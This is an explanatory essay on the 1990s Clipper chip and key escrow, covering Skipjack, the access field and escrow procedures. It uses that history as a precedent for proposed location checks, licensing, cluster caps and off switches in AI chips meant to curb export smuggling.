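# The Clipper chip and 1990s key escrow as a precedent for government-mandated features in AI chips

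## The encryption dispute that produced the Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was an encryption chip for telephones that the US government announced in April 1993. It scrambled calls so that an eavesdropper heard only noise, but the government would hold a copy of every chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could recover the conversation. The chip sold poorly, and by about 2000 the government had abandoned the approach.

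Clipper returned to political debate in 2025 over AI chips, the processors, mostly in data centres, that train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips, to stop smuggling. Senators were considering it for the annual defence bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Other proposals would have a chip stop working without a valid licence, or let someone other than its user switch it off. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, opposes such built-in controls. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* presents Clipper as "everything wrong with built-in backdoors". A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses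 its normal protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law has also cited Clipper in arguing against the Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, calls the comparison misguided, arguing that Clipper existed to decrypt private communications and a location check does not.

Both sides are arguing from a thirty-year-old episode in cryptography, and a little cryptography is enough to follow it.

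### Keys, session keys and escrow

Encryption makes a message unreadable with a cipher, which is a fixed series of operations, and a key, which is a secret number that controls how those operations change the message. Anyone with the key can reverse the process. If the cipher is sound, an attacker without the key has to try one key after another until the message becomes readable, so a longer key takes more work to find. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard cipher at the time, used 56-bit keys, which allows 2^56 (about 72 quadrillion) different keys. Skipjack, the cipher inside the Clipper chip, used 80-bit keys, which allows 2^24 (nearly 17 million) times as many.

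Both ends of an encrypted telephone call need the same key. If every call used one key, anyone who stole it could decrypt them all, so encrypting telephones make a new key for each call, called the session key, and discard it afterwards. Two telephones can do this without any earlier contact. In the standard method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, each device sends the other a number computed from its own secret, and both arrive at the same session key. A listener who hears both numbers has no practical way to work out the key.

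When callers encrypt their own conversations, the police can still get a court order and tap the line, but they record only noise, and the telephone company never had a key to give them.

Key escrow is meant to restore access to encrypted communications. A third party holds copies of keys and releases them under set conditions. A session key, which encrypts a single call, does not exist until somebody makes the call, so nobody can deposit it in advance. Clipper's designers therefore gave each chip a permanent key, called the unit key, and deposited that instead. At the start of a call, the chip sent a copy of the session key, encrypted with the unit key, in a short block of data called the access field. Anyone who had tapped the call and could obtain the unit key could then recover the session key and decrypt the conversation.

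### AT&T's telephone device

The first product to carry the Clipper chip did not originally include it. On 10 September 1992 AT&T (1992) announced the Telephone Security Device Model 3600, a box slightly larger than a pocket calculator that plugged in between a telephone and its handset. If both people on a call had the device, they could encrypt the call by pressing a button. It cost $1,195. AT&T marketed it to companies worried about industrial espionage, telling them that theft of proprietary information cost US and Canadian businesses $20 billion a year.

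The box used the DES cipher. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer then starting out at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in his memoir of the affair, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), that the device put eavesdropping, legal or illegal, effectively beyond the technology of the day. He writes that the government worried criminals would use it to thwart wiretaps. Investigators had rarely run into encryption before, because it was expensive and awkward to use. This box worked at the press of one button, and a drug ring with money could afford it.

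FBI papers, still heavily redacted, show part of what happened next. In November 1992 the Attorney General, William Barr, recused himself and left the dealings with AT&T to the FBI's director, William Sessions. On December 23 an official named J. R. Davis urged Sessions to make "one last effort" with General Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser. Davis wanted approval to ask AT&T to put Clipper into its second production run, due to start in early February. The memo, the FBI's *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600 During Phase II* (1992), also records a concern that if word of an "exploitable" chip got out during the handover to Bill Clinton, the new administration might disown the plan to avoid controversy.

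By 9 February 1993, the FBI was briefing Clinton's National Security Council, and the bargain with AT&T had specific terms. Sessions (1993) wrote in *Clipper Encryption* that AT&T would have made 10,000 of the DES devices by April, and that the government would buy 9,000 units for its own agents at about $1,000 each, half what the FBI was paying for other secure telephones. The $9 million would most likely come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. Blaze describes the government's order as AT&T's incentive to cooperate. AT&T announced a Clipper version of the device on the day the government announced the chip, and recalled the DES models, which soon disappeared from the market.

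Blaze also remembers the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codemaking and codebreaking service, drawing up the escrow scheme in a hurry after learning of AT&T's plans. The dates only partly support this. In July 1993 John Podesta, then the White House staff secretary, answered questions from an outside group, the Digital Privacy & Security Working Group. He said that the California company Mykotronx had won the contract for the chip's logic design in late 1991, most of a year before AT&T's announcement, and that the government had been working on essentially the same cipher technology for more than ten years. Officials may have known of AT&T's product very early, but it seems likelier that the chip was already in development, and that AT&T became its first customer and gave the government a deadline.

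### The announcement of April 1993

The White House announced the plan on 16 April 1993. Its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented Clipper as a voluntary joint programme with industry that would improve the privacy of telephone calls "while meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement". Two separate bodies would each hold one part of each chip's key. Investigators would need legal authority for the wiretap, normally a court order, before either body released its part. The Attorney General would buy several thousand devices to show that the system worked, and outside experts could inspect the cipher, which would otherwise stay secret.

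The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the presidential directive behind the announcement, is milder than its reputation. It told the Attorney General to *request* that manufacturers of encrypting equipment install the chip. It also forbade officials to conceal from the public that law enforcement could get the keys. Clipper was in that sense a publicly disclosed backdoor, so the dispute was over whether anyone should accept one.

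The administration had not decided who would hold the keys, and it would not say what it would do if the voluntary approach failed. When asked whether it might then restrict stronger encryption by law, it called this "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. It said that it was not proposing to prohibit encryption outright, but also that it did not accept that every American had a right to "an unbreakable commercial encryption product".

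### Encryption as a munition

Anyone in the United States could lawfully make, sell and use any cipher, but US law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to export any product that contained it. Even offering free encryption software for download over the Internet required a licence. According to Blaze, the government made clear that it would never license a product it could not break, and violators risked prosecution as arms traffickers.

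These export rules also affected products sold in the United States. A firm that sold the same telephone in Chicago and Frankfurt could either make a strong version and a weak one, accepting the cost and incompatibility, or sell the weak one everywhere. Blaze judges that the threat of export controls was more than enough to keep strong encryption out of American products and standards generally. A strong cipher approved for export would have solved the manufacturer's problem. The government could allow Clipper to be exported because it would hold the keys.

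In April 1993 the White House promised only to consider export licences for Clipper products case by case, though it expected to grant them to US companies that wanted to protect their own communications abroad. Blaze's description of Clipper as strong encryption that companies could "freely" export is therefore too generous for that date. Ten months later, the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) announced procedures for exporting Clipper products to most countries. The same statement kept the restrictions on the most sophisticated encryption of other kinds. The inducement to adopt Clipper depended on those restrictions, so an exportable chip with escrow had no special advantage once the government relaxed its export rules later in the decade.

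### The government's argument

*Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 article by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, was the most careful public defence of the scheme. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the secret cipher at the government's invitation, and Smid managed the escrow programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards.

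They argued that court-authorised wiretaps had been essential in preventing and solving serious crimes, including organised crime, public corruption and terrorism, and that encryption good enough to protect a company's secrets would also protect criminals. Podesta considered whether the government could get better at breaking codes instead, but thought this unpromising. Encryption came in too many forms, the cost would be high, and a wiretap is most useful when agents can follow the call as it happens.

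On this view, escrow gave the public better security than it had. Podesta said a supercomputer would need over a billion years to try every Skipjack key. The five outside cryptographers who examined the cipher, including Denning, found no significant risk that it contained a trapdoor or could be broken by any known attack. The chip also gave no one new authority to listen to calls. An agent tapping an ordinary line could hear the call directly, but one tapping a Clipper line would have to certify to two separate custodians that the tap was lawful, and would get nothing intelligible until both complied. Podesta concluded that escrow strengthened the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. His argument is fair for people who would otherwise have used an unencrypted telephone, but not for those who would otherwise have bought the DES model.

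I think Podesta's strongest argument concerned the government's own purchases, and it does not depend on suspicion of the public.

Federal agencies wanted stronger encryption than DES for their own use, and private buyers had previously adopted products that the government had paid to develop. If the government released a better cipher without escrow, it would be equipping people it might later need to wiretap. Skipjack stayed secret for the same reason. If the NSA had published it, any firm could have built an equally strong product that gave the government no access. But secrecy meant that everyone except the five reviewers had to trust the cipher without examining it.

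### The objections and the standard of February 1994

Opposition began on the day of the announcement, when Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility called for a public debate in *CPSR Statement on White House Plan*, which Banisar (1993) sent to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts. Blaze recalls people asking how the government would guard its store of keys, why they should trust a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret, and why industry should pay for special hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software.

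In July 1993 NIST began collecting formal comments on a draft standard. Replies came from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, and nearly all those from industry and individuals were hostile, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had gathered and forwarded 225 of the replies, so the totals reflect the views of organised critics more than public opinion. Two hundred individuals and five industry organisations wanted a guarantee that the standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption, and 193 individuals objected to the secret cipher.

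Only 20 individuals and one industry organisation asked why a criminal would choose an encryption system that the government had announced it could decrypt, the objection that matters most for the chip's purpose. Podesta had already conceded that "no doubt some, particularly those intent on thwarting authorized wiretaps," would buy something else or encrypt a call twice, once with Clipper and once with a cipher that had no escrow. But he expected the "vast majority" to buy Clipper products because they would be good, easy to use and readily available.

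The expectation that criminals would use Clipper telephones had some basis. They used ordinary telephones even though everyone knew the police could tap them, and they might have used Clipper telephones too if those had become standard. But that required Clipper to spread nearly everywhere, and the administration had given up the means of forcing it to when it decided, by July 1993, not to propose any law limiting other encryption. Clipper's success then depended on whether people with no reason to fear a wiretap would pay for a chip that made one possible.

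The Commerce Department approved the Escrowed Encryption Standard (FIPS 185) on 4 February 1994, more than three months after the directive's deadline. The standard covered voice, fax and computer data sent over telephone lines, and was voluntary even for federal agencies. In practice, it let agencies order escrowed devices without a formal waiver from the DES standard. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of NIST, admitted that "the vast majority of comments were negative" and said many came from people who misunderstood or disbelieved the promise that the standard would stay voluntary. The government named NIST and a division of the Treasury as the two holders of the keys. NIST expected the escrow system to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. AT&T, with its telephone box, was the only company to bring a full product based on the standard to market.

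## How the Clipper chip let investigators decrypt a call

Before a conversation began, each Clipper chip sent a 128-bit block called the access field. It contained the chip's number, which identified the unit key to request, and an encrypted copy of the session key. Investigators had to get both from the tapped line because the government had no further contact with a chip once it was in a customer's telephone.

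### Setting up the call

When two people have AT&T's telephone device with a Clipper chip inside and one of them presses the button, the devices first use Diffie-Hellman key exchange to agree on an 80-bit session key. Each device then displays four characters computed from that key. Blaze explains that the callers can read these to each other to check that nobody is intercepting the call and posing to each of them as the other. An impostor would have agreed on a different key with each caller, so the characters would not match.

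The Clipper chip first becomes involved when the device passes it the session key. The chip builds the access field from the key and a starting value, a 64-bit number that is not secret and keeps the two chips in step. Each device sends its own starting value and access field to the other. The receiving chip checks the field and decrypts nothing until it has accepted a valid one. Both chips then use the same session key to encrypt and decrypt the speech, which the devices have digitized.

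The field contains a copy of the session key so that a wiretapper can decrypt the call. The receiving chip already has the session key, and it could not read the copy because only the sender's unit key can decrypt it. The receiving chip's check is meant to ensure that the caller sent the copy.

### What the access field contains

| Part of the field | Length | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip number | 32 bits | Identifies the unit key that investigators must request |
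| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Opens the call to anyone who has the unit key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Exposes a false or damaged field to the receiving chip |

The chip used the family key, an 80-bit key shared by every Clipper chip it could communicate with, to encrypt all three parts together. Under NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), equipment could not further encrypt or alter the field before sending it.

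The field used two keys because the chip's number and the session key needed different protection. The chip could not encrypt its number with the unit key, because an investigator needed the number to find out which unit key to request. Sending the number unencrypted would have let any eavesdropper identify the telephone, so the chip encrypted it with the family key, which hid it from outsiders but not from the government. But every chip contained the same family key, so anyone who extracted it from one chip would have had it for all of them. The chip therefore encrypted the session key with the unit key as well.

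A checksum is a short number computed from a longer piece of data. The sender attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the results match. A simple checksum for the account number 472 is 3, the last digit of the sum of its digits (13). If a clerk typed 475 by mistake, the digits would add up to 16, and the 6 would not match the attached 3. A checksum like this catches accidental errors, but anyone who knows the formula can alter the number and attach a matching checksum. Clipper's formula was secret, and the chip's tamper-resistant casing was supposed to protect it.

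The receiving chip could not check the chip number or the encrypted session key because it did not have the other chip's number or unit key. Blaze worked out by experiment that the checksum had to depend on the session key and the starting value, which both chips had. The chip he tested rejected a field left over from an earlier session key, a field with the wrong starting value, and a field with any single bit changed. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, few enough for a computer to try, as Blaze went on to show.

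The check was meant only to guard against "rogue" devices. Denning and Smid worried that such a device could hold an encrypted conversation with an honest user's Clipper telephone, with all of Skipjack's protection, while sending an access field that was useless to the government. They accepted that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps could use some other cipher between themselves.

### From the wiretap to the chip number

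An investigator with a court order would take it to the telephone company, which would normally relay the tapped line to a government monitoring site. If the agents there suspected encryption, they would feed the line into a decrypt processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board. The processor needed a physical key to start, and its operators could only choose from a menu of escrow commands. Chip programming began in September 1993, but investigators had no machine that could decrypt a call until about eight months later. In mid-1994 the government had one prototype.

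The processor first needed the family key. Two officials called family key agents each kept half of it, and their representatives had to bring both halves to the site on disks. The processor could then decrypt the access fields passing in each direction and show the two chip numbers on its screen. Investigators then knew which chips were in use, but still could not decrypt the call itself.

Investigators would then request the unit key of the suspect's chip. With that key they could decrypt both sides of the conversation, just as an ordinary wiretap picks up both speakers. They did not need the other person's unit key, because both chips used the same session key.

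### Asking for the unit key

The two escrow agents, NIST and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division, each held one half of every unit key. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), they were chosen because both could protect sensitive information and respond quickly when a wiretap ran into encryption.

On the same day, the Department of Justice published its rules for releasing the halves, *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994). The rules covered federal criminal, foreign-intelligence and state wiretaps separately, but all three required a written certification to both agents. The certification had to name the agency doing the tapping and the person responsible for the certification, state that the tap was lawful, and give the source of its legal authority,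 for instance by a court docket number, and the date that authority ended. It also had to confirm that the calls used escrowed encryption and give the chip's number and the decrypt processor's serial number.

In a federal criminal case, the investigating agency could make the certification itself. A government lawyer had to confirm it in writing only "as soon thereafter as practicable", but the escrow agents had to release their halves of the key when they received the certification, so investigators could be using the key before any lawyer had confirmed the request. State cases were stricter, because the chief prosecutor of the state or locality had to submit the request. The rules did not require the escrow agents to see the court order in any of the three kinds of case.

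The rules also gave no rights to the people whose calls the government decrypted. If officials broke the rules, a defendant could not use the violation to have otherwise lawful wiretap evidence thrown out. The rules did require both agents to keep the certifications, and the department to state in its wiretap reports to the courts' administrative office when it had used escrowed keys.

Two officers from each escrow agent would open a double-locked safe, copy that agent's encrypted half of the key onto a fresh disk, and carry it to the monitoring site. There they would compare the processor's serial number with the one in the certification before loading anything. The government planned to replace this process with electronic transmission and wanted investigators to start decrypting within two hours of a valid request. When Denning and Smid wrote, the agents had not yet released a key for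 a real wiretap.

### Combining the two halves

The processor combined the halves with an operation called exclusive-or. It compares two bits, and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. A four-bit key is enough to show how it works:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Unit key | 1 0 1 1 |
| First half, chosen at random | 0 1 1 0 |
| Second half, the exclusive-or of the two rows above | 1 1 0 1 |

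Taking the exclusive-or of the two halves recovers the key. The first bits, 0 and 1, differ, so they give 1. The second bits are both 1, so they give 0. The third and fourth pairs both differ, so the result is 1011, the original key.

Suppose a thief steals only the first half, 0110. If the missing half is 0000, the key is 0110. If it is 0001, the key is 0111. Each of the 16 possible missing halves gives a different one of the 16 possible keys, and all are equally likely, so the thief knows no more about the key than before the theft. The same is true for someone who steals only the second half, because the first half was random.

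Each "half" of a unit key was 80 bits long, the same length as the key itself, so the word is slightly misleading. Cutting the key down the middle would have been much weaker, because each agent would have known 40 of the 80 bits, leaving 2^40 (about a trillion) possibilities for the rest. The outside panel that reviewed Skipjack measured about 89,000 encryptions a second on one processor of a Cray supercomputer (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993, *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*). At that speed, trying every possibility for 40 missing bits would take less than five months, compared with more than 400 billion years for 80 bits.

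Once the processor had the unit key, it could decrypt the session key in each access field and use that to decrypt the conversation. Agents could then decrypt the calls they had recorded while waiting for the key and follow new ones almost live.

The escrow agents released a key to the chip that would open any call it had made or would make, whether or not a court had authorised the tap. The cryptography set no time limit, so the government relied on procedure to limit the key's use. An investigator had to order the decryption processor to destroy the key by the date the court order expired, and the escrow agents would then receive confirmation. If none came, they were to alert the Justice Department. The government intended later processors to delete keys automatically.

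### Programming the chips

VLSI Technology manufactured the first chips without keys, and Mykotronx then programmed them in a secure room of the kind the government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. At least one officer from each escrow agent had to be present. If one of them stepped out, everyone had to leave, and it took both officers to unlock the room again.

The officers arrived with sealed disks of random data and typed in arbitrary characters. A workstation combined these to generate two random numbers for each chip. One became the unit key and the other the first half of the escrowed key. The exclusive-or of the two gave the second half. Another machine then wrote the unit key, the family key and the chip number permanently into the chip, at about 120 chips an hour. At that rate, the government's planned order of 9,000 telephone devices would have taken 75 hours.

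Before saving the halves to floppy disks, the workstation encrypted them with a further key made from two numbers, one from each escrow agent, so neither agent could read even its own half without the other's number. The officers carried the disks back to their agencies in tamper-evident packages, with four copies of each half in case of loss. Denning and Smid stress that no person ever needed to see a key, because the workstation and the processor handled them all internally.

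The published standard called for each half of a key to be "independently generated and stored by an escrow agent". In practice, one computer generated the whole key, using randomness from each agent, and then split it. During a programming session, that machine had both halves of every key in the batch. The split protected the keys once they were in storage. Until then, their safety depended on the locked room, the witnesses, and a program that the officers ran at the end to erase the keys from the workstation.

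### Capstone, the chip for computers

Clipper was a telephone chip. The NSA developed a more capable chip, Capstone, for computers, with the same cipher and the same kind of access field. The fact sheet *Capstone Chip Technology* lists Capstone's additions, including digital signatures, a public-key method for agreeing on session keys, and a random-number generator that drew on physical noise. A Capstone chip could set up its own session key, which a Clipper chip had to get from the telephone device.

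Capstone went into a card the size of a credit card that plugged into a computer, initially to secure e-mail in the Defense Department's new message system. The NSA called the card Tessera, then renamed it Fortezza when the first name turned out to be another card maker's trademark. Blaze recalls that the other company wanted nothing to do with key escrow.

The system was easier to test on a Capstone card than on AT&T's telephone device. Scaldeferri (1994), presenting the card for the NSA, counted 35 commands that it supported. Blaze did his experiments on a card, for which he only had to write a program. The telephone device had no outside connection for testing access fields, so he would have had to remove its chip and build his own interface to it.

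### The secrecy and review of Skipjack

The NSA classified the Skipjack cipher and the method of building the access field. The public standard named both but did not describe them. A company that wanted the details needed a security clearance and an agreement with the NSA. The key lengths, the contents of the access field and the rules for releasing keys were public.

The secrecy kept Skipjack out of products without escrow. It also made a rogue device harder to build, since anyone who knew the cipher, the field method and the family key could have made one. According to Brickell and colleagues, Skipjack was also kept secret because publishing it would have exposed techniques used in the ciphers that protected classified information. It was designed in 1987 and descended from a family of ciphers developed in 1980.

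The panel's five members were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Denning, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. Maher was not a disinterested choice, since he was working on the chip's use in AT&T's telephone device at the time. The panel first met in June 1993 and reported on 28 July. NSA staff explained the cipher and described the agency's own attempts to break it, and the panel ran tests on an NSA supercomputer. The panel wrote that a study as thorough as the one DES had received would have taken many years of work, so it concentrated on checking how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher.

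The panel estimated how long Skipjack would last by comparing it with DES. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer, and each extra bit doubled the work of trying every key. If the price of computing power halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for breaking Skipjack to cost what breaking DES cost in 1993. The panel also concluded that Skipjack would remain strong if its design became known, because they had assumed an attacker who knew it.

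The panel's conclusions covered only the cipher. The panel left the system as a whole to a later report because the government was still designing parts of the escrow system. The flaw that Blaze found the following year was in the access field, which those conclusions did not cover.

The government made Skipjack public in June 1998, for reasons that had little to do with its critics. According to the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998), the NSA was declassifying Skipjack and Capstone's key-exchange method so that companies could build software and smartcards that worked with Fortezza cards. Nextgov's *NSA to declassify two security algorithms* (1998) linked the decision to the Defense Department's e-mail system. *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (1998) says the NSA wanted Fortezza in software and could get it only by declassifying both algorithms. Software cannot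 hide a cipher as a tamper-resistant chip can, because anyone with a copy can reverse-engineer it. Publication also let any programmer use Skipjack without an access field, which the secrecy had been meant to prevent.

Outside cryptographers began analyzing Skipjack at once. Within about a week, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) had broken a version of the cipher that left out three of its 320 exclusive-or operations, though not Skipjack itself. Their attack, described in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, needed about a million steps and 512 messages of the attacker's choosing. NIST withdrew the Escrowed Encryption Standard as obsolete in October 2015.

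## What the proposed controls on AI chips would do

The United States can block exports of AI chips to China, but officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds a chip once it has gone to a buyer in another country. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler created a Malaysian shell company that got 2,400 chips from a reseller. The company put them in a Malaysian data centre so that inspectors would find them there, then sent them on to China. Exporters are supposed to check buyers against an official blacklist, but a new shell company is not on it. Setting one up takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while the investigation that gets it listed can take years.

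Chips often change hands several times. Nvidia sells some directly, but others pass through server builders, distributors and small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert them. Inspections are expensive for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the small agency responsible for them, and smugglers can stage them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working copies of the servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, stood in for equipment that had already left when inspectors came. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local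 law firm during the inspection.

Nobody knows how many chips reach China this way, but *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls the diversion itself "indisputable".

Poor information also hurts honest buyers, because a government that cannot tell them from smugglers has to restrict everyone. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Chips that could show their location might make such blanket rules less necessary. Some researchers, more ambitiously, want chips that could enforce limits on training dangerous AI models, under national law or a treaty.

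The technical term for these proposed features is "hardware-enabled mechanisms," and a plainer one is "chip-based controls." They range from a check that only reports a chip's location to a switch that can shut the chip down.

### Location verification

A location check first establishes which chip is answering. Advanced AI chips already contain a private key, a secret number unique to each chip. The chip can use this key to produce a digital signature, which is a number computed from the key and a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine, but cannot forge one. In a location check, the private key signs messages and does not give anyone access to the user's data.

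*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip sends back a signed response. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × time ÷ 2

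The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and nothing travels faster. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. But the lower limit holds only if the signal went by fibre all the way. A smuggler who sent it partly by radio or satellite, at nearly the full speed of light, could make a chip 1,200 km away appear to be within 1,000 km.

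The chip may be much closer than either limit. Internet traffic takes indirect routes, busy equipment slows it down, and the chip needs a little time to compute its signature. Each delay makes the chip look further away than it is, so the measurement shows only that the chip is somewhere inside a circle around the server.

For export controls, one circle around a server is often enough. Hainan, the large Chinese island nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km from the city, so a reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. With several servers, officials can narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap. It is harder to confirm that a chip has not crossed a nearby border. If the border were 150 km away, the chip would have to reply to a server right beside it within 1 millisecond.

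A slow reply leaves open whether a chip is in China. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume in such cases that it is. That would stop smugglers from evading the check by artificially delaying replies, but it would also put honest owners with poor connections under suspicion, and they list false alarms among the problems still to solve.

Satellite navigation would be more exact, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that satellite signals often cannot get through data centre walls and that an attacker can fake them.

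Only the signed reply has to leave the chip. It identifies the chip, and its timing narrows down where the chip can be, but it contains nothing about the models or data the chip is processing. The chip's maker, the export bureau or an independent company could run the servers that receive the result. CSET recommends an independent operator certified by the bureau, to avoid conflicts of interest. The operator can report a suspicious result, and officials can then send inspectors, but neither can use the check to stop the chip. A designer could add that power by making the chip restrict itself in a forbidden country. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the text of the Chip Security Act cannot be read to require this.

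The method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track a chip in a crate. It also assumes that the owner cannot copy the private key out of the chip and use it to respond from somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's software would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. CSET expects the system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks its shortcomings have received too little attention.

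### Offline licensing

Offline licensing works like a prepaid electricity meter. The owner loads a licence for a certain amount of computing, and the chip tracks how much it has done. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads another licence.

The chip could count operations, energy or data sent to memory. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits. The argument is that cycles are fairly easy to measure and give a good idea of how much computing the chip has done. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up a licence for 3.9 quadrillion cycles in about 30 days of continuous work.

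The licence is a small file signed by the provider. The chip stores the provider's public key in memory that the owner cannot alter, and uses it to reject forgeries. Each licence identifies one chip, so an owner cannot use a copy of it on other chips. It also contains a number that increases with each new licence, so the chip can reject a licence it has already used.

The licensing is "offline" because the chip needs no connection to the provider while it runs. An owner could bring the licence into the data centre on a memory stick. The provider has to know the chip's number, and could estimate from the renewals how heavily the owner uses the chip. The provider does not learn where the chip is or what it is computing, unless the provider requires that information for renewal.

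The licence provider could be a regulator or the chip's maker. It can stop a chip by declining to renew the licence, but only after the current one runs out. If a thief stole a chip running at full capacity on the first day of a 30-day licence, the chip would keep working for another 29 days. Shorter licences would reduce this delay, but every owner would have to renew more often.

### Limits on large clusters

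Developers train the largest AI models on clusters of chips that constantly exchange results. O'Gara and colleagues say such a cluster typically has more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A control on the connections between chips would make a cluster like this hard to build but leave each chip usable for smaller jobs.

In one version, called a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles chips into a group. The chips can exchange data with each other at full speed, but their connection to anything outside the group is very slow. A more flexible version caps the number of chips that can connect, and a regulator or other authorised party could later raise or lower the cap. In this version, each chip has its own cryptographic identity and checks other chips' identities before exchanging data with them.

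To enforce a cap on cluster size, the chips have to identify themselves to each other, but they don't have to report anything to a government. If regulators want to confirm a cluster's size themselves, its owner has to send them a verifiable list of the chips in it.

The cap does not stop a chip from working on its own, but lowering it could break up a cluster in the middle of a job, because the chips would reduce or shut down their communication. Both versions would also disable a chip that detected unauthorised changes to its software or connections.

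Governments could use such limits to allow exports they would otherwise refuse. According to CNAS, the US export bureau asked in October 2023 for ideas for chips that could limit the training of large models and might then qualify for an exemption. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes selling chips with restricted networking to countries that could not buy normal ones.

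Owners could get around a cap on fast connections between chips by passing data through each server's main processor, though it would move more slowly. Researchers are also getting better at training a single model across distant sites with slow connections, which would make the cap less useful. Limiting connections to a fixed set of chips would be difficult too, because chips fail and have to be replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at a US supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 450 replacements a year, and there would have to be a secure way to add each one to the set.

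### Off switches

An off switch lets someone other than the user disable a chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. A smuggler could block a remote command to stop by keeping a chip off the internet, but a chip with this design would stop once permission no longer arrived.

The proposed chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each one controls something the chip cannot do without, such as part of its addition circuitry or a junction that directs data. A block goes through these steps:

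1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, and the function it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner would probably pass on to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that particular number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block shuts off its function again.

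An old licence is useless because the block asks for permission with a new random number each time.

This is a stricter form of licensing, with the check repeated all over the chip. To get round it, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The blocks would add little hardware, since 10,000 of them at 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Issuing the licences would be a bigger task. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two licences per block per day, so a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two billion licences every day.

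The requests contain random numbers and no user data. Petrie leaves open who would answer them, but suggests a national regulator or the countries in an international agreement. Whoever answered them could stop every chip under their authority by refusing further licences. The chips would keep running until their allowances ran out or someone turned them off. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so owners would have time to restore a broken connection before their chips stopped working.

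### Flexible guarantees: flexHEG

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single device, called a flexHEG, that could enforce location checks, licences and cluster limits, which would otherwise each need their own mechanism. The device could also enforce rules that have not been written yet.

The AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism would erase the secret keys inside and could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip.

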